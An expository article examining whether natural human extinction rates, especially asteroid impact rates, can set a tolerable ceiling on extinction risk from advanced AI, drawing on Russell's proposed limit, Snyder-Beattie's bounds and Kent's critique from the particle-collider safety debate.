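# Natural human extinction rates as a yardstick for tolerable AI catastrophe risk

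## Natural extinction rates and the search for a limit on AI risk

The natural extinction rate of humanity is the yearly probability that the species dies out from causes its ancestors also faced, such as asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and disease. Nobody can measure it directly, because humanity has not died out, but survival over at least 200,000 years means that the rate cannot be high. Some people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) propose using this rate, or the rate of one known hazard such as asteroid impact, as the limit on the extinction risk that advanced AI may add. The proposal meets a practical need, because a developer's promise that an AI system is safe "with high probability" is indefinite until someone chooses a figure, and engineering alone does not supply one.

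### Where the number enters

The need for a figure is clearest in guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined and defended in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that ordinary testing can miss serious faults, and they would pair the AI with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure that outsiders can audit. In the formal definition, the specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a policy (the rule by which the AI picks its actions). The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result lies in "some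 permissible set". Choosing that set requires a figure, which Dalrymple and colleagues left open. They wrote only that the specification should encode "societal risk criteria", ideally determined by collective deliberation.

David Dalrymple also directs a research programme along these lines at ARIA, a British public funding agency. The programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), described specifications as demands about what happens in the world, for instance that, "with high probability", some formally defined harm does not occur. One of its examples caps the probability that an AI controller harms a person who would have stayed unharmed had the AI done nothing. Such a cap concerns the risk that AI adds to those people already face, as does a comparison with asteroids. The programme planned to fund two to four teams of social scientists to develop ways for diverse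 groups of stakeholders to set acceptable thresholds.

Such groups have no records of human extinction to draw on, as they would for power cuts or delivery failures. This is much of the natural rate's appeal, since it is one of the few figures about extinction that do not start from a guess about AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed a number on this basis. In pre-trial testimony in December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, he said that the risk from AI should be comparable to, or lower than, the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. He thought humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reproduces part of the testimony.

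### Rates, probabilities and time

A figure like Russell's means little without its time period, in this case a year. The usual way to handle the time period comes from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which assumes a constant extinction rate, μ. Fossil studies of how long many kinds of organism lasted suggest that this is a good approximation. With a constant rate, the probability that humanity survives beyond time t is e^(-μt), and the probability that it dies out before then is 1 − e^(-μt). If the rate varies, the same formulas hold with μ replaced by the average rate over the period.

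When μt is small, 1 − e^(-μt) is almost equal to μt, so the risk over a century is about a hundred times the risk over a year. A yearly rate of 1 in 14,000 becomes about 1 in 140 per century, and using the full formula changes that result by less than half a percent. This approximation fails for large risks. At a yearly rate of 1 in 100, it gives a 100% chance of extinction within a century, while the full formula gives 63%.

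Current opinions about AI show why the conversion matters. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1.05% per year, roughly a million times the level Russell thought people would accept. The same article gives the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%, but without a time period, so it can't be converted to a yearly rate.

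Russell's own arithmetic has this problem. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. On that occasion he scaled down from a tolerable chance of nuclear meltdown, 1 in 10 million per year, rather than from asteroid risk. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Whitworth lists estimates from company leaders of 10% to 25%, again with no time period. If the 10% is a yearly risk, it is 10 million to 100 million times too high. Spreading it over about a century gives Russell's multiple. The estimates are far too high on either reading, as he concluded, but a verifier could not use a threshold that left a factor of a hundred unsettled.

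### Extinction and other disasters

The event needs to be defined as carefully as the period. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) explains in *Extinction of the human species* that a catastrophe would cause human extinction only if it removed virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. "Global catastrophe" is a much looser term, with proposed thresholds including 10 million deaths, $10 trillion of damage, or the loss of 10% of the world's population.

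Disasters of that lesser kind are far more common than any plausible rate of natural extinction. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts eleven events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a base rate of 2% per year. For events that killed 10%, the rate is 0.2% per year, or 1 in 500. All of these events were epidemics, wars or famines, and humans played a large part in many of them, so the rate is not a natural one. Even so, if past rates set the limit for each size of disaster separately, the permitted rate for killing a tenth of humanity would be more than a thousand times the permitted rate for extinction.

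Safety engineers can keep such cases apart with a societal risk curve. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as a curve that sets how often per year society will tolerate adverse events of each magnitude. Russell similarly told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". The natural extinction rate could supply at most the far end of such a curve, the limit for human extinction.

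Permanent loss of human control is harder to compare with natural extinction rates. Dalrymple and colleagues name two outcomes that worry prominent AI researchers, the end of the human species and its "permanent disempowerment", in which people go on living. The wider term "existential risk" covers both. ÓhÉigeartaigh, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines it as including the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. An asteroid either kills humanity or leaves survivors to rebuild, and nothing in the natural record corresponds to a population that survives indefinitely under the control of something else. An AI system could therefore stay below a limit drawn from asteroids and still carry a large risk of disempowerment, unless the specification dealt with that outcome separately.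 Loose use of the term "P(doom)" obscures the difference between extinction and other catastrophes. Whitworth defines it as the probability that AI would cause catastrophic harm to humanity, which is a broader event than the extinction Hubinger had in mind and so naturally has a larger probability.

### Upper bounds and estimates

Most of the headline figures for natural extinction are upper bounds, meaning that the true rate is very unlikely to be higher and may be far lower. Someone who has lived beside a river for ten years without a flood can rule out a flood every year, but cannot tell from this whether floods come once a century or once in a thousand years.

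Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered it impossible to estimate humanity's natural extinction rate directly, since *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct. They also did not trust a sum over known hazards, because it would leave out the unknown ones. Instead, they looked for rates too high to fit the length of time humanity is known to have survived. They judged each rate by its relative likelihood, which is the probability of surviving that long at the given rate divided by the probability at a very low reference rate of 10^-8 (1 in 100 million) per year. For 200,000 years of survival, a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year has a relative likelihood of one in a million, and a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year has a relative likelihood of 1 in 10. The strictest of their headline bounds, 1 in 870,000 per year, is lower because it counts the 2 million years that the whole genus *Homo* has survived. It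 also uses the 1 in 10 standard, so it carries only the same modest confidence as the 1 in 87,000 figure.

Later writers sometimes blur the distinction between an upper bound and an estimate. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues "estimate" a yearly probability of natural extinction below 1 in 870,000, and a reader who misses the word "below" would mistake the upper bound for an estimate of the probability itself. He also passes on risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the figure doesn't account for how old hazards might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

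In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2019 paper, estimated the risk from all natural causes together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million. A rough calculation gives a similar range for asteroids. The impact linked to the end of the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago, and one such event in that time is a rate of about 1.5 × 10^-8 per year. Scholars disagree about whether some people would survive an impact of that size. If only one in ten such impacts would cause human extinction, the extinction rate drops to about 1.5 × 10^-9 per year.

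| Source of the figure | Kind of figure | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues: 200,000 years, relative likelihood 1 in a million | Upper bound | 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in 140 |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues: 200,000 years, relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Upper bound | 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 870 |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues: 2 million years, relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Upper bound | 1 in 870,000 | about 1 in 8,700 |
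| Ord: all natural causes | Estimate | about 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid impact alone | Estimate | 10^-8 to 10^-9 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |

These numbers are easy to confuse because some are per century and others per year. "One in several thousand" fairly describes the strictest bound per century, 1 in 8,700, but as a yearly figure it would be a hundred times too high, and higher than even the loosest bound allows. Ord's 1 in 10,000 per century looks close to the loosest bound of 1 in 14,000 per year, but it is about seventy times lower.

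A limit on AI risk therefore depends heavily on which estimate of natural risk it uses. If Ord's estimate is right, a rule that let AI add 1 in 14,000 per year would permit about seventy times the natural risk, though its drafters might sincerely describe it as "no worse than nature". A limit based on asteroids alone would be a hundred to a thousand times stricter than one based on Ord's figure for all natural causes. The yearly rates in the table span a factor of about 70,000, and any of them could be called "the natural risk" in conversation.

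Supporters of a natural ceiling hold that AI should add no more extinction risk than nature already does, and Russell's comparison with asteroids is a strict form of that view. Critics reply that a danger nobody chose does not justify creating an avoidable one. Others would set the limit without using the natural rate, either by adopting the standards that regulators apply to nuclear reactors and similar hazards or by weighing the risk against the benefits AI might bring. Much of this dispute is about values, but the parties also disagree on three more tractable points: how well anyone knows the natural rate, whether the past looks safer than it was because only survivors can study the record, and whether a yearly rate for a whole species can be turned into a limit that a verifier applies to a particular AI system.

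## The case for natural risk as a ceiling on AI risk

The case for a natural ceiling starts from a danger that people already live with. Its supporters have mostly made it in memos, conversations and interviews rather than in a full-length defence. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. Humanity already lives with the natural extinction rate, and hardly anyone changes their plans because of it.
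2. An added risk much smaller than that rate barely changes humanity's prospects.
3. The figure comes from nature, so AI developers cannot pick it to suit themselves.
4. Comparing one extinction risk with another requires no price on human lives or on the future.

It follows that society can tolerate an AI system if the extinction risk it adds is well below the natural rate, and should reject the system otherwise.

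Toby Ord estimates the natural risk of human extinction at 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, he said on the podcast Clearer Thinking, humanity would last about a million years, which is also the typical lifespan of a species. Over an eighty-year life, the risk is about 1 in 12,500. People have children and found universities without taking it into account. It is less clear whether they have accepted the risk or never thought about it, and the argument is stronger if they have accepted it.

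The effect of added AI risk depends on its size relative to the natural extinction rate, μ. Suppose that AI adds a constant yearly extinction risk α and that there are no other dangers besides nature. Humanity's expected survival time then falls from 1/μ to 1/(μ + α), a loss of α/(μ + α) of its expected future. With Ord's natural rate of about 1 in a million per year and an AI risk of 1 in 100 million per year, expected survival falls from 1,000,000 years to about 990,000, a loss of 1%. If AI were as dangerous as nature, the loss would be half, so a rule that AI must be no worse than nature would permit a very large loss. The argument therefore only works for AI risks far below the natural rate. Even the 1% loss is about 10,000 years, roughly twice as long as people have been writing, so it is small only as a proportion of humanity's expected future.

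The history of catastrophe estimates shows why an outside figure appeals to people. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) recounts a story about Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Some scientists on the project had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Kent, a physicist, could find no calculation that would support such a number. The Los Alamos study gave physical reasons why the reaction would not spread, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the theory, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up.

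A limit taken from nature would at least predate the project. But the available natural figures differ by a factor of tens of thousands, so the limit restrains developers only if someone else chooses which figure applies. Kent opposes the natural ceiling but shares the worry behind it. He wants people to agree on acceptable risks well before any particular experiment, in debates that include experts with no stake in the outcome.

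Comparing AI risk with natural extinction risk doesn't require putting a value on the loss. An asteroid that kills everyone and an AI system that kills everyone destroy the same lives and the same future, so their value cancels out, leaving only the two probabilities to compare. Methods that do value the loss can give very different answers. Kent's calculations lead to a limit of 10^-15 per year if only people now alive count, and 10^-22 if future generations count as well. However, the values cancel only when both outcomes are extinction, and the comparison leaves out any benefits the new technology might bring.

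### The collider debate

Kent named this reasoning "the argument of dominant risk" when reviewing a dispute about particle colliders. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, planned similar experiments under the name ALICE. A letter in *Scientific American* raised the subject of black holes at Brookhaven, and *The Sunday Times* ran an article headlined "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

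Physicists gave most attention to a scenario involving "killer strangelets". A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of strange matter, which nobody has observed. If strange matter were stable, if negatively charged strangelets could exist and if RHIC could make them, one might survive long enough to fuse with ordinary nuclei. It would grow with each fusion, and the runaway reaction would eventually consume the Earth. Most physicists found the theoretical arguments against these three conditions convincing.

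Two groups also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have produced high-energy collisions between heavy nuclei for billions of years, so if colliders could make dangerous strangelets, strangelets should already have destroyed moons and stars. Wit Busza and colleagues worked from the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years. Their revised paper put the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten-year run between 2 × 10^-11 and 10^-5, depending on the assumptions. Arnon Dar and colleagues worked from the observed rate of supernovae, and their main bound for the same ten years was 2 × 10^-8.

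These calculations used evidence from nature to judge the size of the risk, but they did not settle how large a risk would be acceptable. Busza and colleagues originally said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew their reassurances after criticism from Kent, and their revised paper did not try to decide what limit was acceptable.

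Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed the risk from asteroids as a possible justification for accepting the bounds. Kent cites a Brookhaven memo of 17 February 2000 from W. Pratt and colleagues to T. Ludlam and to John Marburger, the laboratory's director. The physicist Francesco Calogero considered the same idea in an article that year. Kent's impression from his own discussions was that many thoughtful people found some version of the argument reasonable, while many equally thoughtful people found it entirely irrational. He agreed with the critics, mainly because he did not think an unavoidable danger could justify adding an avoidable one.

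### The asteroid test

The argument of dominant risk has several versions. In the most permissive, a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks humanity already faces, including those it has created itself, such as nuclear war. In a refined version, the comparison includes only natural risks that are currently unavoidable. Either version becomes stricter if the new risk must be very small compared to the existing ones, rather than just smaller.

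Excluding man-made dangers makes the ceiling on AI risk several hundred times lower, based on Ord's estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Ord puts the total risk by 2100 at about one in six, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points, though this total includes existential catastrophes that fall short of extinction. The remaining risk is nearly 7%, and a rule that counted every existing danger would allow AI to add up to that amount. Ord's figure for natural risk alone is 0.01% per century. Counting man-made dangers would also have the perverse effect of raising the permitted AI risk if the world became more careless with nuclear weapons, while a ceiling based on natural risk would stay the same.

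The asteroid test applies the stricter kind of comparison to a single hazard. Kent considered the impact of a large asteroid to be the greatest known natural extinction risk that anyone could estimate reasonably well. The calculation has three steps:

1. Asteroids 10 km across hit the Earth at an estimated rate of 10^-8 per year, or one every 100 million years.
2. An impact of this size would very probably cause mass extinctions, and humans could plausibly be among the victims. Allowing for the chance that some people would survive may lower the rate by a factor of ten, which gives a human extinction rate of 10^-8 to 10^-9 per year.
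3. Taking the lower end, an artificial extinction risk passes if it is below about 10^-9 per year. In the more conservative version, it must be very small compared to 10^-9.

Applied to RHIC's ten-year run, a limit of 10^-9 per year allows a total risk of about 10^-8. The main bound from Dar and colleagues, 2 × 10^-8, is twice as high and narrowly fails. If a 10 km asteroid impact is assumed to be certain to kill everyone, the allowance rises to 10^-7 and the same bound passes. The lowest bound from Busza and colleagues is one five-hundredth of the stricter allowance and passes easily, while their highest is a thousand times that allowance. Whether RHIC passed therefore depended on the assumptions made about strangelets and, for the Dar bound, on whether anyone would survive such an impact.

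The RHIC figures were upper bounds, so failing the test would not have meant that the collider was dangerous. Kent stressed that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct. But he argued that a bound is reassuring on its own only if one would go ahead even knowing that the risk was that high. Applying the test to AI also requires an upper bound, and AI has no counterpart to the cosmic rays that had already caused similar collisions on the Moon.

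### Nature as a yardstick in other fields

The idea also has some precedent outside physics, because regulators have used natural levels of harm to set limits in more ordinary settings. The best-known case is radiation. In its 1990 recommendations, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice shapes national rules around the world, set a limit of 1 millisievert per year on the public's exposure to artificial radiation, excluding medical treatment. Natural sources other than radon gas deliver about the same dose, and people who live at high altitude or on certain kinds of rock receive at least twice as much. Without assuming that natural radiation was harmless, the commission reasoned that people could hardly call these differences between places unacceptable, so an addition of similar size could serve as a limit.

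The ICRP limit is thus about as large as the natural dose it refers to, so it fits "smaller than" better than "very small compared to". The commission also requires a practice to do more good than harm, and it requires operators to keep doses as low as they reasonably can, even below the limit. A developer who only kept risk below a natural ceiling would be following only part of the precedent.

Railway engineers use a stricter fraction. The European railway standard EN 50126, first published in 1999, includes minimum endogenous mortality as one rule for deciding how safe a new transport system must be. Under this rule, a new system must not significantly raise the death rate of the age group least likely to die, which in developed countries is children between about 5 and 15. The rule sets that baseline at 2 × 10^-4 deaths per person per year. In practice, engineers assume that a person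 may be exposed to about twenty technical systems at once, so they allow each system a twentieth of the baseline, or 10^-5 deaths per person per year. The baseline is only loosely natural, because accidents cause many of the deaths in this age group. A twentieth of Ord's natural extinction rate would be 1 in 20 million per year.

*Acceptable Risk* (1981), a study by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues of how societies decide which dangers to permit, calls the general method "natural standards". The method derives tolerable levels of exposure from the conditions in which humans evolved. Such a standard draws on geological time rather than on the habits of one society, so people in different countries could in principle share it. That makes it useful for judging AI, whose risks cross borders.

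Natural standards are most straightforward when the hazard itself occurs in nature, as radiation does. Advanced AI does not, so supporters of a natural ceiling compare outcomes instead of causes, measuring extinction by AI against extinction by asteroid. The precedents, radiation limits and the railway rule, protect individuals and do not address human extinction.

### Stuart Russell's figure

Stuart Russell has come closest to applying the asteroid test to AI. His limit of about 1 in 100 million (10^-8) per year equals the rate of 10 km impacts in Kent's calculation, before allowing for the possibility that some people survive. It is about ten times looser than the limit of 10^-9 from the collider debate.

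In the deposition that PC Gamer quotes, Russell was asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the extinction risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people across the full range of abilities. He called this the right question, but he compared AI with asteroids and gave a standard to meet rather than a measurement. He could not say where other experts' percentages came from. Asked again, he said that measuring the risk was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. The quoted passage includes no calculation deriving 1 in 100 million from asteroid impacts.

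The jury in the Musk case did not hear this argument. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reported that the judge refused to admit evidence on the subject. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*, Russell testified instead about cybersecurity threats, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and the pressure to win the race for AGI.

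At other times Russell has started from the risk accepted for nuclear power. In the interview with Whitworth, he moved from a tolerable meltdown risk to a lower limit for extinction without explaining how much lower it should be. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, he asked for proof that the companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell used both natural risk and nuclear power as comparisons at a conference in Munich, giving a limit of 1 in 100 million for extinction, "like an asteroid", and an accepted meltdown risk of 1 in a million per year.

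| Source | Comparison | Event Russell wants to limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC Gamer | Asteroids and similar hazards | Extinction | About 1 in 100 million per year |
| Whitworth | Meltdown at 1 in 10 million per year | Extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |
| Future of Life Institute | Nuclear reactor requirements | Loss of control | 1 in 100 million per year |
| Koch | Meltdown at 1 in a million per year; asteroids | Extinction | 1 in 100 million |

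Russell's limit stays close to 1 in 100 million, but the reasons for it change. The nuclear figure ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million, although Koch was paraphrasing a live talk and may have misheard. The limit also applies sometimes to extinction and sometimes to loss of control of AI. If people could survive losing control, the same number is stricter when applied to loss of control. Russell seems to regard 1 in 100 million as a sensible order of magnitude that several comparisons support, rather than as the result of one calculation. His figure therefore depends less on asteroid science, but it is also weaker evidence that natural risk alone can set the limit.

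Russell also uses the number for a different purpose than the people who discussed asteroids at Brookhaven did. They wanted a reason to go ahead, so they needed the claim that any risk below the natural one is acceptable. Russell mostly needs the claim that a risk far above it is unacceptable. According to Koch, he compared the limit of 1 in 100 million with the risk of nearly 1 in 10 that some company leaders acknowledge, and concluded that AI was off by a factor of 10 million. One can accept that conclusion without believing that a company may impose a risk of 1 in 200 million on everyone else. In the Whitworth interview, Russell himself asked who gave developers the right to make humanity extinct "without asking us", a complaint that would apply to small risks as well as large ones.

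In January 2026 he told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that rules are effective only if compliance necessarily brings the risk down to an acceptable level, which for human extinction would presumably be "zero". Taken literally, this rules out his own figure of 1 in 100 million and every other ceiling based on natural risk. He may have been speaking loosely, since 1 in 100 million is close to zero in everyday terms, but a verifier that checks an AI system against a stated probability would have to treat the two as different requirements. The rules he proposed in the interview contained no probabilities. They were "behavioral red lines", such as bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, pass themselves off as human or advise terrorists on biological weapons. His reason was that "safe" is much harder to define for a general-purpose system than for an aircraft.

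Few other AI authors defend a natural ceiling outright, although several use natural risk for other purposes. *The Economics of p(doom)* looks for a maximum tolerable AI risk, but does so by weighing extinction against faster economic growth. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses humanity's survival over the past 10,000 years to argue that human activity would almost certainly be the cause of any human extinction in the next century. This argument explains why AI deserves attention, but it doesn't indicate how much AI risk to accept.

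*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares natural and AI risk to decide whether delaying superintelligent AI is worthwhile. A superintelligent AI that shared human aims could protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, so a delay leaves them exposed for longer. Using Ord's estimates, the paper calculates that a one-year delay adds 0.0001% of natural risk and reduces AI risk by about 1%. If natural hazards were the only other danger, waiting would be much safer. The low natural rate that sets a strict ceiling on AI risk also gives humanity very little reason to hurry.

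## The case against letting natural risk justify avoidable risk

Kent set out most of the case against a natural ceiling in the 2003 paper where he named the argument of dominant risk. His central objection is that an unavoidable danger does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on other people. He points out that nearly everyone now alive would die within 120 years even if natural causes were the only danger. He then imagines an industry that adds slightly to these deaths, killing 10,000 people a year who never chose the extra risk. Few people would sympathise if the industry argued that its victims were "lost in the noise".

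About 60 million people die each year, so the industry's 10,000 deaths would raise the total by a sixtieth of one percent. Spread evenly over today's population, the extra risk would shorten the average life by about a day. The industry would therefore pass even the strict version of the argument, in which a new risk must be very small compared to the natural one, but people would still condemn it. In a world of 8.2 billion people, an average of 10,000 deaths a year corresponds to an extinction risk of 1 in 820,000 per year. This is almost the same as the strictest headline bound on natural extinction risk from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 1 in 870,000.

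Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, called this kind of reasoning the sheer size fallacy and listed it among ten fallacies common in public debates. Curry (2013), in a blog post also titled *Fallacies of risk*, reproduces its form: people accept risk X, risk Y is smaller than X, and so people should accept Y. The conclusion doesn't follow, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than its size. The reasoning would be more persuasive if taking on the smaller risk removed the larger one, but a new AI system doesn't remove natural risks such as asteroids, so humanity would face both.

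It also matters who bears the risk and who gains from it. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* describes someone who takes risks to earn a fortune. The expected harm may be the same whether he endangers himself or somebody else, but the two risks are not equally acceptable. AI developers risk their own lives along with everyone else's, but they choose the risk and stand to earn far more from it than most of the people they expose.

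A supporter of the natural ceiling can reply that this objection rules out too much. Drivers, airlines and chemical plants all impose small avoidable risks on people who never agreed to them, and banning every such risk would bring ordinary life to a halt. Kent was not convinced by a similar complaint, that strict limits on catastrophe are "impossibly Utopian". He thought that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have reduced the collider bounds a great deal, and he wanted to see specific examples of worthwhile activities that a strict limit would prevent before relaxing it. The reply does succeed against an absolute ban on imposed risk, but it doesn't support the natural ceiling, because people accept the risks of traffic in order to travel, whatever the size of the asteroid risk.

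Supporters do better to make the more modest claim that the natural level of risk is only a ceiling. Kent's paper words the principle in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is a licence, under which a new artificial risk is acceptable *if* it is smaller than existing risks. The other, which he calls a refinement, is a ceiling, under which a new risk is acceptable *only if* it is smaller than the natural risks that people cannot currently avoid. The ceiling leaves open whether a risk below that level is acceptable. Kent states the asteroid test itself as a licence.

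The industry example refutes the use of natural risk as a licence for any smaller risk, but not its use as a ceiling. The ceiling would rule out an industry that killed 100 million people a year, because that exceeds natural mortality. It would not settle whether an industry that killed 10,000 was acceptable, so the owners would have to justify those deaths in some other way. Similarly, under the ICRP's radiation limits, a dose is not acceptable merely because it is below the limit.

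### Asteroid risk is becoming avoidable

Kent also objects that the asteroid test assumes people either cannot avoid the risk of extinction by asteroid or find it small enough to tolerate. In 2003, when deflection was still only a proposal, he thought people could avoid this risk with existing and foreseeable technology.

Space agencies have since tried deflecting an asteroid on a small scale. On 26 September 2022, NASA crashed its 580 kg DART spacecraft at 6.1 km per second into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes, more than models had predicted, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026). A real defence would need to change an asteroid's path around the Sun, and the collision also did this slightly, according to ABC News' *Europe's Hera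 spacecraft begins close inspections of asteroid rammed by NASA* (2026).

The European Space Agency's Hera probe reached the pair in November 2026 to inspect the damage. *Newsletter December 2026* (2026), from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, describes a crater spanning the full width of one side of Dimorphos and apparently untouched ground elsewhere. The asteroid is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders are moving around it. Researchers need Hera's measurements to work out how reliably the technique would deflect a different asteroid.

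An asteroid capable of causing human extinction would be much harder to stop. At 10 km across, it would have about 290,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. In *Don't Forget To Look Up*, Lubin and Cohen (2022) calculated what it would take with six months' warning. Waves of penetrators carrying nuclear explosives would break the asteroid up a month before impact, throwing the pieces outward at 5 metres per second so that they missed the Earth. For a rocky asteroid, this takes about 7.6 megatons of energy. Judging by an old underground nuclear test, only about 2.3% of an explosion's energy would go into moving the rock, so the devices would need a total yield of about 330 megatons and would weigh 83 tons.

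Lubin and Cohen call this "conceivable using existing technology", but nobody has tested it. Current thermonuclear devices would not survive the shock of burrowing into the asteroid, and the nuclear test ban treaty restricts the development of new ones. Lubin and Cohen also know of no object this large on course to hit Earth.

Astronomers have removed much of the uncertainty by searching for asteroids. In Govorit Moskva's *Astronomer Explains the Absence of Asteroid Threats to Earth in the Next 100 Years*, Sergei Yazev of the Institute of Solar-Terrestrial Physics in Siberia says astronomers now know of almost all near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km, and none of these pose a threat. If he is right, the chance of extinction by asteroid this century is well below the long-run average that the asteroid test uses. Most of the remaining danger from large impacts would come from comets, which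 can arrive from the outer solar system with little warning.

The search for smaller objects is less complete. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by 2020, and The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* puts progress at 43% of that goal. NASA plans to launch a dedicated space telescope no earlier than September 2027. An object of that size could level a city but could not end humanity, so the delay hardly affects the extinction rate. But the search shows that governments treat asteroids as a danger to reduce, which makes it harder to argue that society has accepted the risk.

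This leaves supporters of the asteroid test with an awkward choice. If only unavoidable risks count, the limit on AI risk should fall as planetary defence improves, so a new NASA telescope for detecting asteroids could mean tighter rules for AI developers. If supporters instead fix the limit at the long-run impact rate, it stays constant but no longer describes a risk that people live with. The second option is workable for a ceiling, because a stable number matters more there than public acceptance of asteroid risk. A ceiling based on all natural causes has less of this problem, since nobody has tested a way to stop a supervolcanic eruption.

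### When an upper bound is reassuring

Kent's rule for upper bounds applies to any natural risk figure, not just the one for asteroids. Suppose scientists can show only that the probability of catastrophe is no higher than p₀. Kent says people should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the probability was exactly p₀. If they would not, the bound alone is not reassuring enough, and they need further evidence, such as a theoretical reason to think the true risk is lower.

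In the collider debate, Arnon Dar and colleagues did not apply the rule. From their bound of 2 × 10^-8 on the risk from RHIC's ten-year run, they concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, or 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk equaled the bound, the expected number of catastrophes over that time would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. The calculation showed only that the collider was unlikely to destroy the Earth early in those 500 million years.

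Wit Busza and colleagues made a related mistake, and in a note added in 2015 Kent guessed at its cause. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance of the Moon surviving that would be around e^-10,000, so its survival rules out a near-certain catastrophe. But the exponent shrinks in proportion to the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets drops to one, and the Moon survives with probability e^-1, or 37%. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is still far too high.

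The bounds on natural extinction also use an exponential, e^(-μt), but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues required stronger evidence before ruling out a rate. For 200,000 years of survival, the standard that Busza and colleagues used would give a bound of 1 in 200,000 per year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose higher bounds, 1 in 87,000 or 1 in 14,000, which are less likely to understate the natural hazard. A regulator who wants to avoid permitting too much AI risk would err on the low side instead. The bound of 1 in 14,000 is the most certain to hold for nature, but it would also make the most permissive limit on AI.

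Expected deaths per year indicate roughly how permissive the natural extinction rate is as a yardstick. They equal the yearly probability of extinction multiplied by the number of people alive, here 8.2 billion.

| Yearly risk, if AI were allowed to reach it | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | Upper bound: 200,000 years of survival, relative likelihood 1 in a million | about 590,000 |
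| 1 in 87,000 | Upper bound: 200,000 years of survival, relative likelihood 1 in 10 | about 94,000 |
| 1 in 870,000 | Upper bound: 2 million years of survival, relative likelihood 1 in 10 | about 9,400 |
| 10^-8 | Rate of 10 km asteroid impacts; Russell's figure for AI | 82 |
| 10^-9 | Asteroid test, allowing for survivors | about 8 |

These figures are averages for a risk that would kill no one in almost every year and everyone in one year. Under Kent's rule, someone who uses the loosest bound on the natural extinction rate to justify AI risk must be willing to accept an average of 590,000 deaths a year, about as many as malaria causes. At the asteroid rates, the average is closer to the death toll of a serious industrial accident every year.

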